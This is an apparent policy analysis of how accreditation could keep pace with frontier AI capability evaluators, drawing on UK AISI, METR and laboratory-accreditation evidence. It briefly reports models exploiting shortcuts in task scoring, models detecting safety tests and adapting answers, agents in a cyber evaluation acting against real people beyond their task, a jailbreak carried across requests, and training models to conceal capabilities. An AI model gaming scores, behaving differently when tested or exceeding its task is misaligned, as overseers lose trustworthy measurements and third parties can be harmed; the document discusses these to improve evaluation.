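Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write in each attempt, and this limit can also go out of date. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in tests on a simulated corporate network, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. UK AISI also found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. A limit that was ample for the models of 2024 can therefore be too low for those of 2026.

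The 59% figure appears in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance published on 29 May. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 does better when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the information the model needs during a long session. An evaluator that left compaction out would underestimate the model.

A careless set-up can also produce a score that is too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours. Staff then read the records and found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the difference equals nearly five months of progress, so checking the records manually is at least as important as using up-to-date tasks.

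OpenAI recommends different set-ups for different claims. To compare two models, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To estimate how dangerous a model could be, it should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably assemble. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a lower bound. To test safeguards, it should match the resources of a serious attacker. UK AISI did this with GPT-5.5 by building a custom scaffold that carried a successful jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, from one request to the next.

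The distinction explains why UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold for its self-contained cyber tasks. It knows that this set-up understates what models can do, but needs it to compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. A competent evaluator may therefore keep an old set-up on purpose, so an assessor would have to ask what claim the result supports before deciding that the method was out of date.

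OpenAI is advising the people who test its own models, so its guidance deserves some caution. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, which could tie them to a product that OpenAI controls. But following most of the advice would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, and UK AISI's separate results support the main point about budgets.

Models also increasingly recognise tests (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026), so a test that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

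### The parts of an evaluator's competence that last

Much of what an evaluator does has changed little. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, recommends comparing models with human baselines, checking automatic scoring against human experts, and developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and testing on another. Tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would lead an evaluator to overestimate the model. In METR's 2026 procedure, staff also choose and adjust the scaffold on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. An assessor who learned to check these things in 2024 could still check them now.

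NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes that met in Seoul in July, has taken a similar approach. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) follows the steps of an evaluation in order and covers the evaluator's objectives before its choice of tests. An evaluator's ability to explain what it wants to find out, and why a particular test would reveal it, does not depend on which models are current.

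Rules on record-keeping and independence should also last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes an example that could stay the same for years. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

Tasks, scaffolds and elicitation go out of date much faster. UK AISI's early list of elicitation methods includes better prompts, different model settings, further training, breaking the safeguards and scaffolding. All of these are still relevant, but the list omits the token budget and compaction, both of which can change the result, according to OpenAI's guidance. An evaluator that had mastered the whole list would still have had to learn more within about 18 months.

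Statistical methods mostly go out of date slowly, because the reasons for repeating runs and reporting uncertainty do not change when a developer releases a model. But an analysis can need revision when the tasks become too easy, as METR's correction in March shows. An assessor should probably check that an evaluator's statistician reviews the method whenever scores approach the maximum.

Security is harder to classify because the aim of keeping a dangerous test contained is permanent, but the controls can become inadequate quickly. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. UK AISI had made the test more realistic by giving the agents internet access, so that they would have the same tools as an attacker, but its controls were not strong enough for what the agents then did.

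UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they ran, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. An assessor might have been right to approve its controls a year earlier, but that approval would have meant little by August. Accreditation bodies would do better to review containment as often as they review scaffolds, at least for evaluators that let models attack computer systems.

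### How much of an assessment is still current

A simple model can turn these rates of change into a rough answer about accreditation cycles. Assume that an evaluator replaces half of the methods that assessors examined every *h* months. After *t* months, it still uses a share of 2^(−*t*/*h*). If assessors examine every method once every *S* months, the average share still in use over the whole interval is:

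*h* / (*S* ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*S*/*h*))

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. If *h* is six months and assessors come once a year, the calculation is 6 / (12 × 0.693) × (1 − 0.25), or 54%. The result depends heavily on *h*:

| Time in which the evaluator replaces half its methods (*h*) | Check every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | 34% | 18% | 9% |
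| 6 months | 72% | 54% | 34% | 18% |
| 12 months | 85% | 72% | 54% | 34% |
| 24 months | 92% | 85% | 72% | 54% |

These are averages, and the share of examined methods still in use is lower just before the next check. With *h* at six months, an evaluator would still use 25% of the examined methods after one year and less than 1% after four. UKAS visits every year, but the 48-month column applies to any test that its assessors examine only once in a cycle.

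The average depends only on the ratio of *S* to *h*. To keep it at 90% when *h* is six months, specialists would have to examine every method about every eight weeks. No accreditation body is likely to do that, and evaluators would have little time for their work if one did.

If an evaluator replaces old methods one for one, the percentage measures how much of its current work rests on methods that an outsider has examined. A low percentage does not mean that the evaluator is doing badly, since one that never changed its methods would score 100% and would probably be useless by now. But if the percentage is 18%, people who rely on the accreditation are mostly trusting the evaluator's own decisions about new methods. That strengthens the case for assessing how the evaluator makes those decisions, if assessors can do so.

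The shape of the decline matters less than *h*. Suppose instead that every method lasts exactly 12 months and that the evaluator has methods of all ages when the assessors arrive. Half of them will again be gone after six months. Checks every 12, 24 and 48 months then give average shares of 50%, 25% and about 13%, slightly lower than in the table.

The model is more useful if it separates the parts of competence that go out of date quickly from those that do so slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of what assessors examine has an *h* of six months and the other 60%, such as record-keeping and experimental design, has an *h* of five years. With a full check every four years, an average of 53% of what they examined would still be current. Nearly all of that would be the slow parts, but the fast parts matter more to someone who wants to know whether the evaluator found a model's hacking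 ability. If specialists checked the fast parts every year and left the rest on a four-year cycle, the average would rise to 68%. Checking everything every year would raise it to 78%, at a much higher cost.

### What the half-life might really be

Six months is only an assumption, but METR's history gives one hint about the real figure. METR introduced its measure in March 2025, enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026 and added much longer tasks that November, so the changes came about ten months apart. If METR had discarded every old task each time, an assessor visiting at a random moment would have had an even chance of seeing the whole set replaced within five months. But METR expanded the set, so *h* for its tasks is probably longer than five months.

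Scaffolds may go out of date sooner. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If every adjustment counts as a new method, an assessed set-up might last only until the next release, about ten weeks later. If the method is METR's procedure for choosing and adjusting scaffolds, it may last for years. Anyone estimating *h* first has to decide what counts as a replacement, and the accreditation body has to decide the same thing when it writes a scope.

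Methods may also be going out of date faster than they did. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. If *h* was six months at the old pace and shrinks in proportion, it is now about three months. A yearly check would then give an average of 34% instead of 54%, with a range of 24% to 46% depending on the pace.

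That estimate concerns a single company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There is also no strong reason to expect methods to age exactly in proportion to capabilities. Evaluators could keep up more easily if AI systems built the new tests, but AI systems have had little success so far, and evaluators still depend on people to replace the tests that matter most. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

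Evaluators could supply the data to determine *h* by recording when they first and last used each task set, scaffold and elicitation procedure, and why they changed it. The reasons would be needed because replacing a broken test is different from replacing a slow one. An analyst would have to include methods still in use, because counting only discarded ones would underestimate how long methods last. The public lists that some accreditation bodies already require under flexible scopes would provide many of the dates, but not the reasons.

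Accurate dates alone would not show how much an outdated method worsens an evaluation's results. An evaluator could measure this by running its previous set-up alongside the new one whenever it tests a model. If Fellgate's January scaffold still gave nearly the same result in December, a long gap between checks would matter little, however often Fellgate had changed it. But even a yearly check would be too slow if the old scaffold missed half of what the new one found.

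## Whether assessors can tell that an evaluator will adapt

The faster an evaluator replaces its methods, the more its accreditation depends on its adaptive capacity, meaning its ability to notice when its methods no longer work and replace them with sound ones in time. Supporters of flexible scopes assume that assessors can judge this ability. Most of the evidence on whether they can comes from laboratories that test food, blood or rock, and from a few exercises in which government institutes tested the same AI model.

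### What an assessor could examine

Adaptive capacity has at least five parts, and ISO/IEC 17025 already asks for something close to each:

| What the evaluator has to do | Clause of ISO/IEC 17025 | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a method has failed | 7.7, monitoring the validity of results | Warning signs written down in advance, and dated reviews that show when staff acted on them |
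| Develop a replacement | 7.2.1.6, planned development by competent staff | The history of the code, including attempts that staff abandoned |
| Validate it | 7.2.2, validation of methods | Old and new methods run on the same tasks, with results from tasks that nobody used for tuning |
| Retrain staff | 6.2, competence and authorisation | Someone who did not build the method runs it and gets the same result |
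| Correct past reports | 7.10, work that goes wrong, and 7.8.8, amended reports | A list of earlier reports that staff rechecked, and dated notices to customers |

Clause 7.7.2 also requires laboratories to compare their results with other laboratories' results where they can. *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories* notes that the standard accepts comparisons outside formal proficiency-testing schemes. This helps AI evaluators, who may have no formal scheme to join.

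An evaluator that follows current guidance will have records that an assessor could check without being able to build a hacking test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep the settings they rejected, and log the model version, the company serving the model and the exact version of the code. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests tuning a method on 70% to 80% of the test items and reporting results only from items that staff did not look at while tuning.

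The guidance is less useful for judging whether an evaluator can develop a replacement, because it does not cover how to build new evaluations. It also leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. The AI Security Institute says the network's members plan to focus on agents in their next guidance.

Clause 7.10 applies when work breaks the laboratory's own procedures or its agreement with the customer, but an evaluator can follow its procedures perfectly even when they are obsolete. The clause also applies when monitoring results miss specified criteria. If Fellgate had specified a 90% success rate as its warning sign, it would have to consider whether its earlier results were still sound once a model exceeded that rate. Without a written threshold, an assessor would have much weaker grounds for requiring that review.

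The standard sets no deadlines for these steps, so assessors would have to work out from the dates whether the evaluator acted in time. They should be careful about setting a strict limit, because METR would have failed a rule that required a replacement within three months. It took more than six months to publish updated measurements after warning about its own tasks.

### Why good records can mislead

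Records show how an evaluator handled past changes, but the next change may be of a different kind. For example, a good record of updating multiple-choice questions would not have shown whether an evaluator could move to agent tasks.

An assessor who sees only a procedure and its supporting data could easily approve a rule that doesn't hold for other tests. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe how institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. An evaluator that took part could have written "2.5 million tokens is enough" into its procedures, with good data to support it. Yet that limit would have been far too low for UK AISI's simulated corporate networks, and Seah and colleagues warn that their finding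 may not hold for more capable models.

Good paperwork can also hide weak technical judgement. *Meta-audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* (Wilson, Smye and Wallace, 2015) reviewed 333 internal audits of a public health laboratory from 2000 to 2013, nearly all against ISO/IEC 17025. The audits found 188 breaches. The reviewers judged that 170 of these had no likely effect on results or service, and that only one had probably affected results. In that case, a machine had been miscounting bacterial colonies, and both internal and external audits had missed it. Staff discovered the fault because five samples from an outside testing scheme gave results beyond the acceptable limits over ten months.

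The study covers one laboratory, and Wilson and colleagues plainly dislike accreditation. Auditors would also find few serious faults in a good laboratory. Most of the breaches that could have affected results came in the first two years, when staff were new to the system, so accreditation may have helped them improve. ISO/IEC 17025 also now requires comparisons of the sort that outside samples provide, where they are available. The study is therefore a better argument for weighting test results above paperwork than for abandoning accreditation.

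Assessors could test judgement directly by giving staff faulty work to review. The joint exercise would be a good source of examples. In one set of 79 tasks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An assessor could give Fellgate's staff 50 records of attempts, ten of them with planted faults, and count how many they find. This would be cheap and would not require a frontier model, but it would only test whether staff notice familiar kinds of fault.

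### Accredited and unaccredited laboratories

Several studies have found little or no difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories in proficiency tests. If assessors were good at identifying competent laboratories, one would expect the accredited ones to do better.

The most relevant study is *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM* (Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues, 2025). In it, 31 laboratories in 21 countries measured natural radioactivity in phosphate ore and in phosphogypsum, a waste product of fertiliser manufacture. No detailed standard method existed for these difficult materials. The laboratories chose their own methods and had four months to do the work.

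| Share of results | Accredited laboratories | Unaccredited laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Ore: acceptable accuracy | 73% | 82% |
| Ore: unacceptable accuracy | 6% | 14% |
| Phosphogypsum: acceptable accuracy | 69% | 75% |
| Phosphogypsum: unacceptable accuracy | 10% | 22% |

Karfopoulos and colleagues conclude that accreditation did not correlate with accuracy. But accredited laboratories were about half as likely as unaccredited ones to be badly wrong. More of their results fell into a middle category that calls for a warning, partly because they were worse at stating their uncertainty. A few laboratories could account for the difference in bad results, since one reported a uranium figure about 20 times too high. For dangerous-capability tests, avoiding bad errors would be the more valuable quality, so it would be worth checking whether this pattern holds elsewhere.

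Some laboratories also relied on an assumption that does not hold for phosphogypsum. In undisturbed rock, the members of a radioactive decay chain are equally active, so a laboratory can measure one and infer the others, but fertiliser manufacture separates them. The organisers thought laboratories should have reported uranium-238 and thorium-232 in this material only if they had used alpha spectrometry, which measures them directly. Only one of 11 laboratories used it for uranium and two of 13 for thorium.

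Even so, more than 90% of the results for both elements counted as accurate, because the organisers had no independent true value and compared each result with a consensus of the participants. The same could happen to AI evaluators. If they all used last year's scaffold on a new model, their results would agree, and they would all pass a comparison with one another.

Two other comparisons found no clear advantage for accredited laboratories. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* covers test rounds on mould toxins in 2019 and 2020. About three quarters of the methods were accredited, and laboratories got good results with or without accreditation. Many of the unaccredited laboratories may have followed similar rules, which would hide any benefit of following them.

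*External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B\*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* examined laboratories that test for a gene variant and found no significant difference in performance between accredited and unaccredited ones in the rounds where any fell short. Experience with the assessment scheme mattered more, since in the first round all 13 laboratories that had taken part before got the top score, compared with one of the four newcomers. Laboratories that fell short and made corrections met the standard in later rounds.

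These studies measure whether a laboratory got the right answer on one occasion, usually for a substance or gene it already knew how to test for. They suggest that accreditation is a weak guide to routine accuracy among laboratories that take part in such schemes. They give almost no evidence on whether accredited laboratories keep up better than unaccredited ones when their field changes, because nobody followed both groups through a change of method.

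Two studies suggest what assessors might look for instead. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* analysed 3,807 test items sent to hospital laboratories in Ethiopia. The odds of failure were about seven times as high where staff had not taken corrective action after a failed test. The study cannot show that the lack of correction caused the failures, but it suggests assessors should ask to see what a laboratory did after a bad result. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* covers 150 laboratories that use procedures they developed themselves, as AI evaluators do. The laboratories did worse on subtle or complex cases, and a minority made most of the errors. An easy test would probably not have identified that minority.

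### Announced and blind tests

Laboratories usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that this may inflate their accuracy, because the samples arrive in different packaging with different paperwork, they may be easier than real cases, and analysts may behave differently when they know someone is checking. In 2009, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that forensic laboratories use blind tests, in which the sample looks like ordinary work.

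Organisers have been able to run blind tests for decades. Davis, Hawks and Blanke sent samples to 50 commercial laboratories, both openly and blind, to help develop accreditation guidelines for drug testing (*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, 1988). The forensic laboratory in Houston runs blind tests in six areas, including toxicology, firearms and digital evidence, on top of the annual tests its accreditation requires. Its staff first studied how real evidence arrived in each area so that they could imitate it (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, 2019).

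A blind test of an AI evaluator would be harder to arrange. Fellgate has perhaps half a dozen possible customers and knows them well, so a developer would have to submit the disguised model as if it were a real one. The developer would also learn how Fellgate responds, which could help it pass Fellgate's tests later. It would be more practical to tell Fellgate that a test will come during the year, without saying when or what it will involve. Fellgate would still know that it was taking a test, but it could not prepare a special team for the week of the test.

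### The same model in different hands

Several joint exercises by government institutes show how much results depend on the evaluator. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% on school maths problems, while the Americans scored it at 96.4%, so Singapore had recorded almost three times as many wrong answers. The institutes shared their code and records and traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

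On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 when Britain tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the prompt. The British score was a fair measure of the model with basic instructions, but would have been a misleading estimate of its best performance.

The exercise that Seah and colleagues describe was better controlled. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a baseline for the hacking tasks, then each changed different settings. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, while the choice of benchmark mattered most. Making the output more random made one model perform worse and hardly affected the other. An evaluator that tuned this setting on one model and kept it for the next could therefore get a worse result without making an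 obvious mistake.

The gap was much larger in an exercise that Singapore and South Korea reported in January 2026. Both institutes gave three models the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios, running each ten times, to see whether the models could complete them without leaking sensitive data. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe:

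| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but disagreed greatly about how good the models were. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and scaffolds, some of them deliberate. The AI model that scored the runs is a less likely explanation, because human checkers disagreed with it about equally often in both countries.

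Rankings may be enough for a buyer choosing between models, but a regulator applying a threshold needs each model's success rate. If a rule applied to any model that succeeded in more than 10% of runs, model A would be over the limit in Singapore and under it in South Korea.

An assessor could not tell from such a gap which evaluator, if either, was at fault, but could learn more from how the evaluators respond to it. In 2024 the institutes met weekly, read each other's records and found the cause within about two months. An accreditation body could require evaluators to take part in exercises like this and examine how quickly each one found its own errors. But the institutes designed the exercises to improve testing methods, not to grade one another, and nobody had to invent a new kind of test by a deadline.

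### Tests of adaptation itself

Some laboratories in other fields have had to decide for themselves what to test for. In *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 14 veterinary laboratories a description of dying calves, an image of brain tissue, and samples of brain and liver. The laboratories had 14 days to suggest possible causes and 21 days to choose their chemical tests, run them and name the poison. Thirteen correctly identified lead. The fourteenth had sent its sample to an outside laboratory, which reported far too little lead.

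The high success rate shows that such a test is practical, but this one was probably too easy to measure how well laboratories adapt. Lead poisoning is common in cattle, and all 14 laboratories listed it among their first three suspicions. The laboratories had to choose the right existing method rather than develop a new one.

*Challenges in Drug Surveillance* describes a test with less familiar material. Four services that check drugs for users received 20 samples of new psychoactive substances, in batches of two, six and 12, without being told what they contained. The services used their own procedures and had up to two months per batch. Afterwards they met to discuss what had gone wrong. An accreditation body could copy most of this for AI evaluators, starting with one unfamiliar model and adding harder ones.

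The organisers of such a test need to know the right answer. The veterinary organisers added a known amount of lead to healthy liver. Organisers of an AI test could hide an ability in a model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people can train models to conceal particular capabilities. For example, organisers could train an open-weight model to hack well only when the evaluator uses a recent elicitation technique.

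Suppose the assessors prepare 20 new tasks and confirm that the model solves 60% of them with a good current set-up and 30% with last year's set-up. Fellgate receives the model without warning and has 14 days to test it. Fellgate passes if the model solves at least nine of the tasks and the records show that the model did the work.

If the tasks are independent, an evaluator with a good set-up would fail about 6% of the time by chance, and one with last year's set-up would pass about 11% of the time. Raising the pass mark to ten would raise the first error rate to 13% and lower the second to 5%. An accreditation body might prefer the higher mark, because passing an outdated evaluator could do more harm than making a good one try again.

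Chance in the scores is the smaller problem. Even a good evaluator will sometimes miss a new technique, and a mediocre one will sometimes find it. Suppose a good evaluator finds the right set-up nine times in ten and a mediocre one finds it half the time. With a pass mark of nine tasks, their chances of passing would be:

| Number of challenges | Passes required | Good evaluator | Mediocre evaluator |
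|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 53% |
| 4 | 3 | 90% | 36% |
| 8 | 6 | 91% | 19% |
| 16 | 12 | 94% | 6% |

A single pass is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is good, since the mediocre evaluator would pass more than half the time. A single failure is more informative, because it is more than three times as likely for the mediocre evaluator as for the good one. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* similarly compares forensic proficiency tests to calibration checks, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy.

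Adding tasks to each challenge would not help much. Even if every challenge gave a perfectly clear answer, the mediocre evaluator would pass six of eight about 14% of the time. The accreditation body needs more challenges, but at two a year, running eight would take four years, a whole UKAS cycle. By then the staff who passed the early ones might have left. Four a year would be more useful, but each would take an evaluator away from its normal work for up to two weeks. The organisers would also have to vary the kind of change, or evaluators would learn to look for hidden abilities and little else.

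Retesting released models would avoid this artificial element. Six months after Fellgate reports on a model, another team would test the same version with the best elicitation then available and compare the results. ISO/IEC 17025 already lists retesting retained items as one way to monitor results, and an open-weight model is easy to retain. For other models, the developer would have to keep the old version available. The tasks would also have to stay secret.

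Suppose Fellgate reported in March that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks, and in September the other team got it to solve 22. Some of the techniques that team used may not have existed in March, so the gap alone would not show that Fellgate had done badly. It would be fairer to compare Fellgate's result with what other evaluators achieved around the same time, and to check whether Fellgate said its figure was a lower bound. The accreditation body would have to penalise overestimates too, or evaluators could protect themselves by calling every model dangerous.

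Re-tests take months to give a result, so they could not protect anyone who relied on the original report. But they use real models and real advances in elicitation, and over several years they would provide the best record of whether an evaluator tends to be behind. Unannounced challenges could identify the worst evaluators sooner.

### Who could do the assessing

All of this requires people who understand frontier evaluations at least as well as the evaluators do. For instance, the organisers of the hacking challenge would need to know the current best technique before Fellgate found it.

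Such people are scarce. The UK government found that AI assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to hire and keep staff with the right skills. The firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, and newcomers have no clear route into the work. Those findings cover AI assurance in general, and the shortage is probably worse in evaluating dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr and colleagues say that few people are currently proficient at developing biosecurity evaluations, and some of that work requires access to classified information.

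The work would take fairly few hours. If two specialists spent two weeks a year on each of ten evaluators, the total would be 40 person-weeks, less than one full-time job. The difficulty is finding specialists who have no stake in the outcome. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, much of the expertise is in private companies, and outside evaluators depend partly on developers for money. The field is also closely connected. For example, the memo's own contributors include people who have worked at OpenAI, Apollo Research and the British government's institute.

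Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors that would also suit assessors, including disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period when moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. However, a specialist who left an AI developer and waited a year would have fallen well behind the field. A shorter wait, combined with a ban on assessing any evaluator that tests the specialist's former employer, might be a better compromise, but there are so few developers that the ban could rule out almost every evaluator.

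Staff of rival evaluators would have current knowledge, but also a commercial reason to be harsh, or to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Academics have fewer commercial ties, but many lack experience with the latest models and large testing budgets. Government institutes are probably the best source of technical assessors for now, because they have run the joint exercises and do not depend on fees from developers. However, they need developers to give them early access to models, and some would be assessing organisations that they also fund or compete with.

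Accreditation bodies could reduce these problems by dividing the work. Ordinary lead assessors could check dates, corrections and staff records. A few specialists from different countries could design the challenges and set the pass marks before they knew which evaluators would take part. This would leave less room for favouritism than asking one expert whether Fellgate seems adaptable. Accreditation bodies in several countries could also use the same challenges and share the cost.

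## How accreditation has fared in other fast-changing fields

Governments have had to approve laboratories that test encryption software, examine suspects' phones and detect a new virus while the technology kept changing. The security industry has had to approve firms that break into networks for their customers. Their experience gives some evidence about which kinds of approval can keep up.

### Security products

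Many government departments may buy security products only after an independent laboratory has tested them. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against a written set of security claims, and a national authority certifies it. DSIT cited Common Criteria as an example of slow and expensive certification. FIPS 140 is an American standard, also used in Canada, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NVLAP accredits the laboratories that test these modules. Each laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), a joint American and Canadian programme based at NIST. CMVP reviewers question the laboratory before they validate the module.

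The worst delays have come at that last stage. An Intel module waited 250 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a timeline compiled from the programme's public list. The review took 50 days, and the laboratory then spent 40 days on the reviewers' comments. The module was on the list for at least 341 days in all, until May 2026. An Amazon module spent 329 of its at least 377 days on the list waiting, according to sec-certs. Leading AI developers each release a model about every 71 days, so each would release about five during a year-long wait.

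ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000, including consultant and laboratory fees. It puts the queue alone at nearly two years, much longer than either of these modules waited, so the typical delay is uncertain.

The programme had too few reviewers. In September 2025 it had about 15 staff and 236 modules on its list, according to Lawlor (2025), who works for the testing company Lightship Security. The programme validated seven modules in August and September. At that rate, it would have needed about five years to clear the list.

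An accredited laboratory had already finished testing a module when it joined the list and could test other modules while that one waited, so none of the wait was spent accrediting laboratories. Accrediting AI evaluators would create a similar queue only if a government also insisted on checking every evaluation report before accepting it.

NIST's first measure, in February 2024, was to offer provisional validation to modules submitted before 1 January that year, as Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* describes. By then, only 19 modules had passed under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. Lawlor found that the measure had not significantly shortened the process. In autumn 2025 the programme decided to review some modules less fully, such as software at the lowest security level, and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

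It has come close. NIST's *Modules in Process List* contained 182 modules on 24 November 2026 and gave the status of 174. Reviewers were working on 72, and 50 were back with laboratories to answer comments. Only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of those had joined the queue within the previous month. The other four, all from SK hynix, had waited 11 months or more, perhaps because a laboratory has to pay NIST's fee before a review can start. The lighter reviews probably helped, though some vendors may also have put off submitting modules.

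Even with a short queue, the process takes months. SafeLogic's new module reached the programme on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, it was still in the comment stage.

Patches are a harder problem because a validation covers only the exact version of a module that the laboratory tested. If the vendor repairs a security flaw, a government customer may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired module without validation. NIST accepts shorter submissions for changes that do not affect security and for repairs to publicly known flaws, but the vendor still has to wait for a decision. Google's BoringCrypto library appeared four times on the November list, at three different stages, presumably because Google had changed it while earlier versions were under review.

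Common Criteria certificates also apply to a named version of a product. A developer that makes minor changes can have the certificate extended to the new version by analysing how the changes affect security, but major changes require another evaluation.

A FIPS 140-3 validation lasts five years, according to NIST, and Common Criteria certificates normally last as long. NIST set a single cut-off date of 21 September 2026 for modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2, after which government agencies could keep using them only in existing systems. Lawlor noted a year before the cut-off that vendors could no longer submit revised versions of these modules, so a vendor that repaired one had to meet FIPS 140-3 to get the repair validated.

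These schemes are most relevant to proposals for certifying AI models themselves. A certificate for an exact version of a model could be obsolete before anyone issued it. The parallel with evaluators is weaker because cryptographic laboratories, unlike evaluators, test against a written standard and know the correct output of an encryption calculation. But a government that wanted to review evaluators' reports before each release would need enough reviewers from the start, and would be recruiting them from the same small group of specialists as the accreditation bodies.

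### Digital forensics in England and Wales

Police forces use commercial tools to extract messages, pictures and location records from suspects' phones. When a phone maker changes its software, a tool may miss data until its vendor releases an update. The police must then decide whether the updated tool is reliable enough to produce court evidence.

UKAS accredited a few digital forensics units between 2000 and 2004, but most did not seek accreditation until the Forensic Science Regulator, the official responsible for the quality of forensic evidence, required it. In December 2011 the Regulator announced that all digital forensic work would need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation by 2015. In August 2014 the Regulator postponed the deadline for most of this work to 2017. UKAS attributes the delay to units' doubts about being ready. This history comes from UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence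 (FRS0104)*, submitted to Parliament in January 2019.

Many police forces missed the new deadline too. Twelve organisations had obtained 17 accreditations by October 2017, covering only part of their digital work, according to Police Professional's *Forensic regulator calls for statutory powers as ongoing cuts 'threaten' criminal justice*. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 2017* criticised forces for investing too little, which left staff preparing for accreditation alongside their ordinary jobs. Progress remained slow. By July 2022, FCN, a support network for police forensics, had helped 23 forces prepare for accreditation in crime scene work or digital forensics, and 12 of them had succeeded (FCN, 2022).

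UKAS reviewed 61 first assessments of digital units, or of new kinds of digital work, between 2015 and August 2018:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average number of mandatory findings | 49 |
| Assessments that led to no offer of accreditation or a reduced scope | 14 |
| Assessments that required an extra visit | 56% |
| Average time from application to accreditation | 19 months |
| Fastest and slowest | 9 and 26 months |

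The pace of technology explains only part of this. Many of the findings, such as missing procedures, poor records and staff who signed statements before anyone had confirmed their competence, would also have applied to a laboratory in a slow-moving field. The units were learning to work under a quality system for the first time, and AI evaluators new to accreditation could have similar trouble.

Software updates caused a separate problem. Units had often checked that a tool worked without validating the whole method they used it in, and UKAS found that they had no way to show that a method was still suitable after an update. One assessor judged that a unit's decisions about which updates required new validation were inadequate. Repeating the full validation after every update would leave a unit little time for casework, but with no revalidation it might miss evidence without knowing it.

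While preparing for accreditation, some units also found problems with their tools or methods during validation, and others discovered that staff were less competent than they had assumed. UKAS reports that most units improved at later visits, although it suspended a couple. UKAS charges for assessments and was defending its own work to Parliament, so its general conclusion that accreditation was valuable deserves some caution. But it gave specific examples. In one, two sites run by the same organisation got different results in a comparison and had not properly investigated why.

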